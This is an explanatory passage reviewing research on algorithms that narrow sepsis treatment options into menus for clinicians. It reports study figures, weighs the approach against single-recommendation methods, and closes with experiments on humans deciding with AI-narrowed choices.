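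In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) tried rejecting treatments for a different set of patients, using records of 20,912 intensive-care stays for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors had chosen among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The objectives were survival for 90 days and short-term improvements in organ function and blood lactate.

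The program draws many random weightings of the objectives. For each weighting, it draws one treatment, with better-scoring treatments more likely. It then removes every treatment it never drew. A setting controls how strongly the draws favour the best treatments, so strict settings can also remove treatments that are nearly as good as the best. The last column below shows how often a random menu of the same size would include the doctor's choice.

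| Setting | Treatments left of 25 | Doctor's actual choice kept | Random menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7 | 95% | 79% |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83% | 46% |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49% | 16% |

The program mostly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, such as little fluid with a high dose of the blood-pressure drug. At the strictest setting, about half the time it removed the treatment that the doctor had given. The records can't show whether those removals were correct, because they contain only the result of the treatment that each patient received. Doctors also base their choices partly on information missing from the records.

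Shirali and colleagues had a second program, rather than doctors, pick one treatment from each menu using survival alone. At the strictest setting, its estimated score was 66 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 52 for the doctors, but the standard error was 19.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for giving clinicians a menu of sepsis treatments. A treatment is included if expected survival would stay close to the best available even if the clinician later chose the worst treatments on the menu. Clinicians can then consider side effects and patients' wishes. Because the software compares only survival, the menu may include a dose with the same expected survival as another but worse side effects. The clinician has to notice that the other dose dominates it.

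Other researchers want software to recommend a single treatment. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) and *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimate each patient's preferences and look for the treatment that fits them best. Both test their methods in simulations. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (Duke, Laber and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks the outcomes by priority and applies its method to data from an HIV-prevention trial. These approaches spare the patient a decision, but an error in the estimated preferences or the ranking can lead to the wrong treatment. A Pareto menu avoids this risk, but errors in the estimated effects can still make it wrong.

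The evidence on how people use menus comes from outside medicine. Milani Fard and Pineau found that people who received hints based on such menus did better at a web-navigation task than either unaided people or the computer alone. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players whose options an AI system had narrowed did about 30% better than unaided players and over 2% better than the AI system. Neither experiment tested Pareto dominance. To find out whether these menus help patients, researchers would have to give the menus to some doctors at random and compare patient outcomes, which none of these studies did.
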